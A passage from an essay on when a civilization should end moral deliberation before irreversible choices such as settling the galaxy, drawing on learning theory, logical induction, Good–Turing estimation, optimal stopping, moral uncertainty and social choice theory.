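It is much harder to show that someone has moved too little. Suppose people start with a credence of 0.5 that a moral view is sound. Each year for a century there is a 0.7 per cent chance that someone finds a fatal objection, and if nobody has found one by the end, they accept the view completely. Their credence rises a little each year that no objection appears. About half the time none ever does, and they go from 0.5 to certainty with a total movement of only about 0.003. The other half of the time their credence drops to zero,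 and these large drops bring the average movement up to 0.25. The people who never met an objection reasoned well, but their record looks like that of people who ignored every objection.

Looking at many questions together helps. If people start at 0.5 on 200 independent questions and learn the answer to each, their total movement should average 50. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that it will fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95 per cent of the time. A total of five would be a sign that people became confident without responding to evidence. With only 20 questions, their method gives no lower limit.

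These tests also rely on people's credences regardless of how they were formed. The adults who went through the government's schools might be 99 per cent confident that very simple, happy minds should fill the galaxies. Given that confidence, they should expect almost no further change in their views, and they would pass the test if they never changed their minds.

### Being right without knowing it

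Formal learning theory studies which methods of inquiry are sure to reach the truth eventually. In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold separately described methods that may revise their answers repeatedly before settling on the right one. The philosopher Kevin Kelly later developed this into a general theory of inquiry. It implies that an inquirer can reach the truth and hold it forever without ever being able to tell that she has reached it.

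Suppose someone wants to know whether a computer program will ever stop running. She watches it and answers "no" until it stops, then changes her answer to "yes". She changes her answer at most once and always settles on the right one. If the program never stops, she was right from the beginning, but she can never be sure, because it might still stop in the next minute.

The task would be impossible if she had to announce when she had finished. If she announces after a million minutes that the program will never stop, she would have said the same about a program that stops a minute later, since the two look identical up to then. She can avoid such mistakes only by never announcing that a program will run forever, even when that is true.

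Suppose people accept a moral view until someone finds a fatal objection to it. If they always recognize a fatal objection when they see it and would eventually find any that exists, they will end up with the right verdict. But if the view is sound, they will never reach a point at which the absence of objections proves it. In practice they would also misjudge which objections are fatal. Someone might answer an objection that everyone had accepted, and someone else might then refute the answer. People who always follow the best argument so far will still reach the truth if the reversals eventually end, but they can't put a limit on the number of reversals in advance.

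This rules out certainty that inquiry has finished, but not a high credence, which would rest on a guess about how hard objections are to find. Suppose there is an even chance at the start that a view faces a fatal objection, and nobody finds one in twenty centuries. If people had a 10 per cent chance per century of finding an objection that existed, they should now be 89 per cent confident that there is none. If the chance was only 1 per cent per century, they should be 55 per cent confident. Twenty centuries without an objection don't show which figure is right.

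### Learning by thinking

Augenblick and Rabin's theorem describes people who learn from evidence, but people who deliberate about morality often learn by noticing what their existing beliefs imply. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of learning. It requires a perfectly rational person to be at least as confident in what a claim implies as in the claim itself. She would therefore be certain of every theorem of mathematics, including those nobody has proved, and no valid argument could surprise her.

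*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for reasoners who have not yet worked out all the consequences of what they know. The method treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's credence in the statement, so it costs 50 cents if she considers the statement 50 per cent likely. She revises her prices as a slow process supplies proofs. Roughly, her prices are acceptable if no trading strategy that a computer can calculate efficiently could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

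A reasoner who meets this condition must eventually settle on a credence for every statement. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) sketches the proof. If the reasoner's price for some statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high. She would make at least 20 cents each time, so her total profit would grow without limit and the reasoner would not meet the condition. The result holds even for statements that nobody can ever prove or refute.

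But Garrabrant and colleagues show that the reasoner has no general way to calculate how long she must wait before a credence stays close to its final value. If a program could calculate this, it could also tell provable mathematical statements from refutable ones, by waiting that long and checking whether the credence was near one or near zero. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for all the statements of arithmetic.

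A reasoner can therefore be certain that her credence will settle but have no guarantee that it has settled, even if it has stayed at 0.7 for a thousand years. She still has some reason to trust her present credence, because a reasoner of this kind also learns not to expect her later credences to be predictably higher or lower.

The result carries over to ethics only in part. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and a proof settles the question. Moral philosophers have nothing comparable, so their credences might never stabilize even if they reasoned as well as anyone could. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their algorithm as impractical. But if a civilization has no reliable way to tell that it has finished learning arithmetic, it can hardly expect to have one for ethics.

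### How many arguments has nobody thought of?

A civilization could also try to estimate directly how many arguments it hasn't heard. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose people submit 10,000 arguments about whether to settle the galaxy. Most repeat one another, but 40 make an argument that no other submission makes. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next submission will contain a new argument is 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent.

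To see why, imagine setting aside one submission at random and checking whether its argument appears among the other 9,999. The argument would be new in exactly 40 of the 10,000 cases. If the next submission comes from the same source as the others, its argument should be new about as often, so people could expect to read about 250 more submissions before finding one they hadn't seen.

The estimate depends on who submits the arguments. If all 10,000 people went to schools that taught the same list of arguments, most would repeat it, and their shared education would make the estimate low. If every participant asked a friend to submit the same argument, each argument would appear at least twice and the estimate would fall to zero, although nobody had learned anything. Someone also has to decide when two submissions make the same argument. If stricter judges counted 400 arguments as appearing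 only once where others counted 40, the estimate would rise from 0.4 to 4 per cent.

Even an accurate estimate doesn't measure how important the missing arguments are. Suppose one decisive argument against settling the galaxy is so hard to think of that only one submission in a million would contain it. It would have a 99 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 10,000 submissions, and its absence would barely affect the estimate. The estimate would also be 0.4 per cent if the missing arguments were all trivial variations on familiar ones.

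One remedy would be to measure how far each rare argument moved well-informed people when they first heard it. But the average could be badly misleading. Suppose 39 of the 40 unique arguments each changed people's credence by 0.01, and the other changed it by 0.3. That one argument would account for 96 per cent of the total movement, measured by squared changes in credence. If nobody had submitted it, people would have concluded that new arguments hardly matter.

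Researchers who conduct interviews use a similar rule, called saturation, to decide when to stop. In *What is an adequate sample size?* (2010), Jill Francis and colleagues suggested setting a minimum number of interviews, such as ten, and then continuing until three in a row produce no new themes. This test is weak on its own, because if each further interview still has a 30 per cent chance of producing something new, the next three will produce nothing new about a third of the time.

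Understanding a theme can also take longer than hearing it mentioned. *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, 2017) examined 25 interviews and found that nine were enough to identify the range of issues people raised, but 16 to 24 were needed to understand them well. A civilization could similarly hear every argument about simple minds long before anyone saw how much one of those arguments mattered.

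### Arguments outside anyone's reach

The Good–Turing estimate is designed for arguments that people could already submit but haven't yet. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford describes a harder problem in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it was the best they could think of, and missed alternatives that the evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. Collecting more opinions from Darwin's contemporaries would probably not have helped, since they had the same blind spots.

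Critics of Stanford reply that science now has far more researchers and better methods, so its past failures may be a poor guide to its future ones. This reply would be stronger for a civilization that had used its time to improve how people think about morality. But better thinkers can reach arguments that nobody could reach before. If a new generation of advisers can follow chains of reasoning ten times as long as any human can, the previous 10,000 submissions are little evidence of what the advisers will find. An inquiry that has stopped producing new arguments for one kind of thinker should therefore restart when a substantially better kind becomes available, if the question still matters enough to justify the effort.

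A civilization can roughly estimate how many arguments it has missed by comparing independent searches. Suppose one team lists 200 arguments and another lists 180, with 150 on both lists. The second team found 75 per cent of the first team's arguments. If it was equally likely to find any argument, it also found about 75 per cent of all the arguments there are, which puts the total at about 240. The teams have found 230 between them, so about ten are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. But some arguments are easier to think of than others, and both teams will tend to find the easy ones. This makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate of missing arguments is too low.

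A more demanding test would use arguments that people already know. A civilization could raise a group of capable thinkers without telling them about twenty arguments that had greatly changed people's views in the past, and see how many they rediscovered. If they found 14 in fifty years, they would have missed 30 per cent. A similar group working for as long on a new question would probably miss a larger share of the important arguments, because the twenty in the test were all ones that someone had managed to think of. The six missed arguments might have something in common, such as depending on experience that the group's members lacked, and the civilization could then recruit people who had that experience.

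## When is it worth stopping although doubts remain?

Even a civilization that knew how many arguments it had missed would have to decide whether they were worth looking for. Statisticians call this a problem of optimal stopping, and Abraham Wald worked out an early version of it during the Second World War. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether two thirds or only one third of the shells in a batch work, and she considers both equally likely. She can find out only by firing shells, which uses them up. Each shell that works doubles the odds that the batch is good, and each dud halves them. In Wald's method, she sets limits in advance, say 64 to 1 in favor and 64 to 1 against, and stops when the odds reach either one.

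With these limits she judges the batch correctly 98.5 per cent of the time and fires about 17 shells on average. If she had to fix the number of shells in advance, she would need about 40 to be equally reliable. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates uses fewer observations on average.

The inspector stops while there is still a 1 in 65 chance that she is wrong. Whether that is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much testing another shell would cost. The general rule is to continue as long as the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the expected loss from waiting.

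### What another century is worth

Suppose a civilization must choose between two plans for the galaxy. The right plan is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0.2, and losing everything is worth 0. People have a 0.60 chance of choosing rightly now, and they expect another century of deliberation to raise it to 0.65. Choosing now is worth 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.68, and choosing a century later is worth 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.72. If the century carries a risk r of losing everything, waiting is worth (1 − r) × 0.72, so waiting is better only if r is below 0.04/0.72, or about 5.6 per cent.

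If the century after that would raise the chance of choosing correctly by only 0.001, to 0.651, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 0.11 per cent. People could then be right to stop even though they would still have a 35 per cent chance of choosing wrongly.

Learning counts as a gain only if it might change the decision. The rise from 0.60 to 0.65 could come from a one-in-four chance of a discovery that makes people switch to the other plan, which would then be 20 percentage points more likely to be right. A discovery that leaves the choice unchanged adds nothing to this calculation, even if it greatly changes people's credences. Hedonists and preference theorists, for example, don't have to settle their dispute before they build hospitals.

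The acceptable risk also depends on how bad the wrong plan is.

| Value of the wrong plan | Choosing now | Choosing after a century | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 5.6% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 33% |

In the last row, the wrong plan is as bad as the right one is good, perhaps because it fills the galaxy with suffering. People should then accept a one-in-three risk of losing everything to gain five percentage points.

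A faction might also seize control during the century and impose the wrong plan. Since that outcome is worth 0.2 instead of nothing, the civilization could accept a capture risk of up to 7.7 per cent. But the risks add up, so a 3 per cent risk of collapse and a 4 per cent risk of capture, each acceptable alone, together make waiting slightly worse than choosing now.

### How long to continue

The same calculation gives the best length for a whole deliberation. In the next table, the chance of error starts at 40 per cent. Each century of deliberation removes a fixed share of the remaining chance of error but carries a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. The wrong plan is again worth 0.2.

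| Share of remaining error removed per century | Best length | Chance of error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 40% |
| 3% | 8 centuries | 31% |
| 5% | 13 centuries | 21% |
| 20% | 9 centuries | 5% |
| 50% | 5 centuries | 1% |

People who learn very slowly should stop at once, because waiting gains them too little to justify the risk, and those who learn very fast should stop fairly soon, once they have little left to gain. Bostrom (2026) found the same pattern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he modelled how long humanity should wait before launching AI that far exceeds human abilities. The best delay was longest when safety research progressed at an intermediate to slow rate.

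MacAskill's comparison with choosing a career suggests that deliberation should take a small fraction of the whole future, but in this model the length of the future makes almost no difference to how long deliberation should last. If the first thousand years of a million-year reflection taught people nearly everything they could learn, continuing for the remaining 999,000 years would be a mistake even if the future lasted trillions of years.

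### Insights that come in combination

The simplest way to apply the rule is to compare choosing now with waiting one more century. This works if the civilization learns less in each century than in the one before, as in the last table, because once another century is not worth its risk, no later one will be either. It can fail when discoveries are useful only in combination.

Suppose a civilization needs two discoveries, one about which minds are conscious and one about how to compare populations of different sizes. Each takes a century, and neither helps without the other. Together they raise the chance of choosing rightly from 0.60 to 0.80. If a right choice is worth 1, a wrong choice 0.2 and losing everything 0, the expected value of choosing is 0.68 before the discoveries and 0.84 after both. Each century of waiting carries a 3 per cent risk of losing everything. Waiting one century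 is therefore worth 0.97 × 0.68 = 0.66, which is less than the 0.68 from choosing now, but waiting two is worth 0.97² × 0.84 = 0.79. A civilization that looked only one century ahead would stop when it should continue.

This can happen even when every piece of evidence has the same strength. Someone is 80 per cent confident in a plan and can collect evidence that is right two times in three. One contrary piece would lower her confidence to 67 per cent, two would lower it to 50 per cent, and three would lower it to 33 per cent. The first two pieces can't give her a reason to switch, so if she considers collecting only one or two, she will think more evidence is worthless. But collecting three raises her chance of choosing rightly from 80 to about 83 per cent.

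Looking further ahead is also risky, because anyone who wants to keep deliberating can promise a breakthrough two centuries away. If people had to commit to both centuries in advance, it would be worth waiting only if the two discoveries had at least a 27 per cent chance of being made. Those who argue for more time should therefore say when they expect the breakthrough and how likely they think it is, so that others can hold them accountable.

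### What delay costs

Estimates of the loss from delay can sound enormous. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10^13 stars, and that each could power computers able to simulate 10^25 human minds at once. On these assumptions, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10^29 possible lives. Even if minds can't run on computers, the loss is more than ten trillion possible lives per second.

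Bostrom nevertheless argued for safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any realistic delay would use up only a tiny fraction of the time available, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The expansion of the universe adds a second loss. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimated that humanity could still affect about 20 billion galaxies and that about three become unreachable each year. The first two rows of the table follow from his annual loss rate of roughly one part in five billion, and the other rows are his own figures.

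| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| A century | 0.000002% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |

These figures depend on the leading cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that the limits may not hold if that model is wrong. If the model is right, waiting a year would be worthwhile even if it improved what people achieved in each galaxy by only one part in five billion.

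The risk of collapse matters far more than the loss of galaxies. A 1 per cent risk of collapse in a century is an expected loss 500,000 times as large as the galaxies lost in that century. To keep the total risk over a 10,000-year reflection below 5.6 per cent, the annual risk would have to be below about 1 in 175,000. Over a million years, it would have to be below about 1 in 17 million. MacAskill and Ord put safety from catastrophe before deliberation in their plan, and these figures are a rough guide to how safe humanity would need to be.

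The decision should depend on the risk that waiting adds, since a danger that people would face whether or not they settled the galaxy favors neither choice. Settlement might reduce some dangers. Ord points out that a civilization with independent settlements on many planets is harder to destroy. A few settlements around nearby stars might provide much of that protection without committing the rest of the galaxy, as long as the settlers could be trusted not to rush onward.

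### Keeping options open

In a 1974 paper on the development of natural areas, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why irreversible choices need a stronger case than reversible ones. Suppose a dam would be worth 3 if the valley it floods is ordinary and −2 if the valley contains something irreplaceable, and the two are equally likely. Building now has an expected value of 0.5. But if a survey will settle the question within a year, the builders can wait and go ahead only if the valley is ordinary, which has an expected value of 1.5, minus the value of a year's use of the dam.

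Waiting has an advantage because people can use what they learn in the meantime, and this holds even if they have no special dislike of risk. The advantage disappears if nobody expects to learn anything or if someone else will flood the valley first. In the galaxy example, keeping the choice open for a century is worth 0.04 before subtracting the risks.

An open option is also worth less if the people who hold it may not use it well. Lukas Gloor makes a version of this point in an essay that MichaelA quotes. Some people argue that even those who care most about preventing suffering should want humanity to survive and reflect, because later generations could decide not to settle space if that proved best. Gloor replies that if careful and open-minded altruists controlled the future, they would already have avoided most of the terrible outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from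 cases where events pass a point of no return by accident and compassionate people never get control. He still gives option value some weight, but much less than its supporters do.

His argument is easy to include in the calculation. If there is only an even chance that those in power will act on what people learn, a century of deliberation raises the chance of the right choice from 0.60 to 0.625 instead of 0.65. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 5.6 to 2.9 per cent.

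### Whose values set the scores?

Someone has to decide that the wrong plan is worth 0.2, and this is a moral judgment of the kind the deliberation is supposed to settle. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, offer a way to make decisions before the answer is known. For each option, one rates how choice-worthy it is under each moral view, then averages the ratings, weighted by one's credence in each view. This requires a common scale for the views, and more than one scale may be reasonable.

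MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate the problem with a man who is deciding whether to eat chicken. On the ordinary view, human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, and on a rival view the two count equally. The rival view could make them equal by raising the weight of animal welfare or by lowering the weight of human welfare. With the book's figures, the man should choose a vegetarian meal if his credence in the rival view is above 0.9 per cent on the first version, or above about 99 per cent on the second. They regard the two versions as different theories, and think that how much credence each deserves is largely a moral question.

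The same choice affects when to stop. Suppose a civilization has a credence of 0.6 in one moral view and 0.4 in another, and the two views favor different plans. If the stakes are equal on both views, it should choose the first view's plan, and it could accept a risk of up to 32 per cent for a century of deliberation that would settle the question. If the credences stay the same but the stakes are ten times as high on the second view, it should choose the second view's plan, and the acceptable risk falls to about 10 per cent.

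Waiting carries moral risk too, because some moral views imply that delaying the settlement of space is a serious wrong. How bad it is to wait therefore also has to be averaged across moral views. *Moral Uncertainty* raises a similar objection to some philosophers' argument that vegetarianism is the safe choice because no moral view seems to forbid it. Buying meat from animals with happy lives causes farmers to raise more such animals, and on some views it is wrong not to bring those lives into existence.

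### Is moral knowledge always worth having?

The statistician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who is certain to maximize expected value. *The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) shows that people who are unsure how they ought to decide lack this guarantee. In its example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 or gamble it on a coin toss that pays 96 for heads and nothing for tails. She thinks it equally likely that she should maximize expected value or follow a particular risk-averse rule. She can also ask an infallible oracle which of the two is right and then follow that one. The table gives the value of each option.

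| | Expected value | Risk-averse rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask, then choose | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Both theories rank asking the oracle below gambling, and asking comes last when their scores are averaged, even though the oracle is free and never wrong. This is because each theory also scores the cases in which it is false and Rita rightly follows the other one.

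Russell considers a rule that scores each theory only in the cases where that theory is correct. Under this rule, asking is worth 40, the average of 48 and 32, and becomes the best option. The galaxy example already uses this rule, because it scores each plan by the moral view that turns out to be right. But Russell also finds that always preferring to know the answers to moral and other normative questions is, in general, inconsistent with always preferring to know the answers to factual ones. A civilization therefore can't assume that more moral knowledge is always worth having, even when it takes no time or resources to get. This is more a reason to take care in calculating the gain from deliberation than a reason to stop early.

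### What people alive now would lose

A century of delay would put only a very small share of galaxies out of reach, but almost everyone alive today will be dead before it ends. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom contrasted utilitarians who count every possible future life with those who mainly count people who already exist or will exist anyway. The second group also have reason to value safety, but they must balance it against speed, because existing people benefit from a better future only if they live to see it.

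Bostrom's 2026 model counts only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI kept everyone's annual risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, average remaining life expectancy would rise from about 40 years to 1,400. Launching it at once would then increase life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 per cent. When he allowed for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay was usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk was very high and progress was slow. *Astronomical Waste* had concluded that a single percentage point of safety was worth a delay of ten million years. The results differ mainly because the earlier paper also counted future people.

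*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a paper on artificial general intelligence, also suggests that it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks. The people deciding when to stop may therefore want to stop much earlier than they would if they gave full weight to later generations.

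Defenders of the long reflection can reply that medicine would continue while people deliberated, but Ord would delay superintelligence, among other steps. If superintelligence would end ageing, and people postponed it for a century, about 6.2 billion people would die in the meantime at the current rate. An 80-year-old also has much more to lose from a 20-year pause than a 20-year-old does, and Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors moving sooner.

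People alive now therefore have a strong claim to any benefit that does not commit later generations, such as cures for diseases or an end to poverty. If a benefit can't be separated from an irreversible step, the calculation should include what they would lose by waiting. Suppose that on one moral view, a century of delay is a loss of 0.5 because existing people lose so much, and that its values can be put on the same scale as those of the other views. A credence of about 7 per cent in that view would cancel the gain of 0.04 in the original example, even if the century carried no other risk.

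### A rule instead of a date

People who commit to a date in advance can't adjust it to what they learn while they wait. Bostrom assumed in one version of his model that nobody knows at first how dangerous a new AI is. The chance of catastrophe could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy was to launch early if the system kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing. He concluded that people should look for a policy that depends on the evidence, which helps only if those in charge are willing to follow it.

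Moral inquiry has no test that a plan can pass or fail so clearly, but a civilization can still use a policy of this kind:

1. Identify the irreversible step, and ask whether a reversible one would achieve most of the same benefits.
2. For several possible lengths of further deliberation, estimate how likely people are to change their choice and how much better the new choice would be. Some of the periods should be long enough for discoveries to combine.
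3. Subtract the added risks of collapse and capture, and the losses to people who would die waiting.
4. Repeat the calculation with different moral views and different ways of comparing them.
5. Continue if at least one length of deliberation is better than choosing now, then make new estimates after a fixed interval. Otherwise, stop.

The fourth step may produce conflicting answers, with waiting better on some reasonable scales and worse on others. People then have to decide how much credence each scale deserves. They should be suspicious of a scale that someone proposes only after seeing which answer it gives.

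The estimates in the second step may also be biased. People who own starships may underestimate what deliberation can still achieve, and people whose job is to deliberate may overestimate it. Although people can't check directly whether a century of thought made the right choice more likely, they can check how often it changed the choice. If the chance of a change is one in four each century, there is only about a 6 per cent chance that ten centuries will pass without one. If that happens, people should suspect that the estimate was too high and accept less risk for the sake of an eleventh century.

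## What can be settled when only some questions converge?

The calculations in the last section treated the future as a single choice that people get right or wrong. But a real civilization might agree that nobody should create minds in order to torture them, and still disagree about whether simple minds or rich lives should fill the galaxy. It could then reach a partial verdict, settling the questions on which its views have converged and leaving the rest open. Ord's condition for taking an irreversible step, that people be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their aim, seems to allow for this. To apply it, though, people need a way to tell whether a step depends only on that broad shape or also on details they still dispute.

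### Ranking some options but not others

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long argued that people can make reasoned choices with a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. A civilization could build one by ranking one option above another only if every moral view still under consideration does so. Suppose it is considering four plans:

- **w:** settle the whole galaxy slowly, with humans who have rich lives.
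- **x:** settle only a few nearby stars.
- **y:** fill the galaxy with very simple, happy minds.
- **z:** let whoever reaches a star first do what they like with it.

Three moral views remain, and they rank the plans as follows.

| View | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | w | x | y | z |
| Second | x | w | y | z |
| Third | w | x | z | y |

All three views rank w and x above y and z. They disagree about whether w is better than x and whether y is better than z, so the partial ordering settles four of the six comparisons. A treaty that ruled out y and z would rely only on those four. Launching ships to colonize the whole galaxy would also decide between w and x, which the ordering leaves open.

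*Reason and Justice* (Sen 2016) calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. Here w and x are both maximal, but neither is optimal. Sen's example is Ashraf, who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. However carefully he reasons, Ashraf may be unable to rank the two losses, or even to call them equally bad. He can still see that either loss is better than the destruction of all of Iraq, so he has good reason to choose one of them.

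Unlike Ashraf, a civilization usually doesn't have to act at once. When two options are both maximal, it can start with the one that keeps the other available. In this case, that means settling only a few nearby stars at first.

Whether a civilization should keep comparing w and x depends on why they are unranked. More information or thought could fill what Sen calls a tentative gap in a ranking, but an assertive gap remains even when the reasoning is complete. The people deliberating may not be able to tell which kind of gap they face, just as they may not be able to tell a settled question from a stalled one.

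### One more view

Adding more views can quickly shrink a partial ordering. Suppose a fourth group thinks simple minds are best. It ranks y first, x second because x leaves most of the galaxy free for simple minds later, w third, and z last. All four views still rank w and x above z, but they agree on nothing else, and y is no longer ruled out.

If views ranked options at random, three views would agree on how to rank a given pair a quarter of the time, and ten would agree only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Real moral views have more in common, especially about terrible outcomes, but a civilization that required agreement among every view anyone held might still settle almost nothing. It could ignore views it thought very unlikely to be right, but it would need to defend the cut-off, and people whose views fell below it would object.

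Unranked pairs also create a risk for a civilization that revises its plans one step at a time. With four views, plans w and y are unranked, and so are y and z. People might replace w with y, since y isn't worse on every view, and later replace y with z for the same reason. They would then have z, which is worse than w on all four views. They can avoid this by comparing each new plan with every plan they have given up, as well as with the current one.

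### Agreeing for different reasons

People with different values may support the same verdict. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, discuss a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in Australia's far north. One group wanted to keep the road because it helped the local community. Another cared most about the rainforest but thought tourists using the road would build support for protecting the forest. Both groups wanted the road open, and neither had to accept the other's reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized".

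Rawls's overlapping consensus is more demanding, because each group must have moral reasons for accepting the shared conception of justice. A truce, which Ord also rejected, would not be enough, because it could collapse when the balance of power shifts. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron illustrates the idea with religious toleration. Some Christians support it because each person answers to God for her own beliefs, some secular thinkers because force can't change what people believe, and followers of Mill because they value individuality.

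Waldron suspects that these groups would support different kinds of toleration in exactly the disputes toleration is supposed to resolve. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that everyone in his example is some kind of liberal, so the agreement may not extend to people with very different values.

A civilization could test how far its members agree on a verdict by asking them to apply it to new cases. If everyone opposes torturing minds but hedonists and preference theorists disagree about whether a particular mind is being tortured, the civilization has settled less than it thought.

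### Agreeing about what the dispute is

People can also make progress without agreeing on any verdict. Dryzek and Niemeyer call agreement about the nature of a dispute "meta-consensus" and distinguish three kinds. People may accept that one another's values are legitimate, accept that one another's factual beliefs are credible, or agree on which options they are choosing from and how those options are arranged.

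In Colorado, a mediator brought together 60 to 70 people to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. They included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists saw AIDS as a public health issue, and the fundamentalists saw it as a moral one. After months of meetings, they agreed that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral perspectives. They then accepted a package with moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the fundamentalists disliked. Neither side had changed its values. When a discussion about whether being gay was a choice threatened to turn into a heated argument, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

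The Colorado agreement worked partly because the state could do both things at once. Meta-consensus achieves less when one group's plan would use up what the other needs, although it may still help the groups see which parts of their plans conflict.

### How a shared dimension prevents cycles

A civilization that finds unanimity too restrictive might rank plans by majority vote instead. But as Condorcet discovered, majorities may prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Suppose three equally large groups rank three options for the galaxy.

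| Group | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Settle nothing | Settle a few stars | Settle everything |
| Moderate | Settle a few stars | Settle everything | Settle nothing |
| All or nothing | Settle everything | Settle nothing | Settle a few stars |

Two thirds of voters prefer settling no stars to settling a few, two thirds prefer settling a few to settling all of them, and two thirds prefer settling all of them to settling none. Each option loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

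The third group causes the cycle because it prefers both extremes to the middle. If discussion convinced its members that settling a few stars was better than settling nothing, everyone's preferences would be single-peaked. That is, the options could be ordered, here from least to most settlement, so that each person likes options less the further they are from her favorite in either direction. The median person's favorite then beats every alternative, because everyone who wants less settlement than she does sides with her against more, and everyone who wants more sides with her against less. In the example, settling a few stars would then win both of its contests by two to one.

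List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation has this effect. They used nine deliberative polls in which participants ranked options on thirteen issues, such as how Texas should meet its electricity needs. For each issue, they found the order of options along which the largest share of participants had single-peaked preferences, and measured that share. The table shows the average shares.

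| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The share tends to be higher when there are fewer options, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The largest increase, from 52 to 80 per cent, came when residents of the New Haven area discussed whether towns should share property-tax revenue.

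This happened even though participants did not agree more about which option was best. List and colleagues measured that agreement as, roughly, the chance that two random participants had the same first choice. It fell on nine of the thirteen issues, including revenue sharing. Participants came to understand the dispute in more similar ways, while their first choices became slightly more varied.

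List and colleagues could measure participants' knowledge on some of the issues. On these, the share with single-peaked preferences rose by an average of 15 percentage points among participants who knew more by the end, and by 5 points among the rest. This suggests that learning contributed, although people may also have copied rankings from politicians they trusted. On the three issues that had already received a lot of attention, the share rose among the better informed and fell among the others. A decision about the fate of the galaxy would presumably get a lot of attention too, so a civilization couldn't count on discussion alone to prevent cycles.

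Manipulation can also produce a shared dimension. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the proposed model had parliament appoint the president. Monarchists and supporters of a directly elected president both attacked it as a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this campaign led voters to arrange the options by how elitist they seemed. After a deliberative poll, participants arranged them from republican to monarchist, and the option that beat all the others changed from a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament. People should therefore check whether a compromise survives when they describe the dispute differently.

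### When majorities contradict themselves

Even if majorities can rank every plan, their answers to separate questions may be logically inconsistent. Suppose everyone agrees that the galaxy should be filled with simple minds if, and only if, such minds are conscious and adding happy minds makes the future better. Three groups of equal size answer as follows.

| Group | Are simple minds conscious? | Does adding happy minds make the future better? | Should simple minds fill the galaxy? |
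|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each group is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. If the civilization settles the two premises first, it seems committed to filling the galaxy with simple minds, although two thirds of its people oppose this. If it votes directly on the plan, it rejects the plan but has no consistent explanation of why.

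List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method can accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, treat all people alike and all questions alike, and always return a complete and consistent set of answers. A method can meet the other conditions if it is allowed to leave some questions open.

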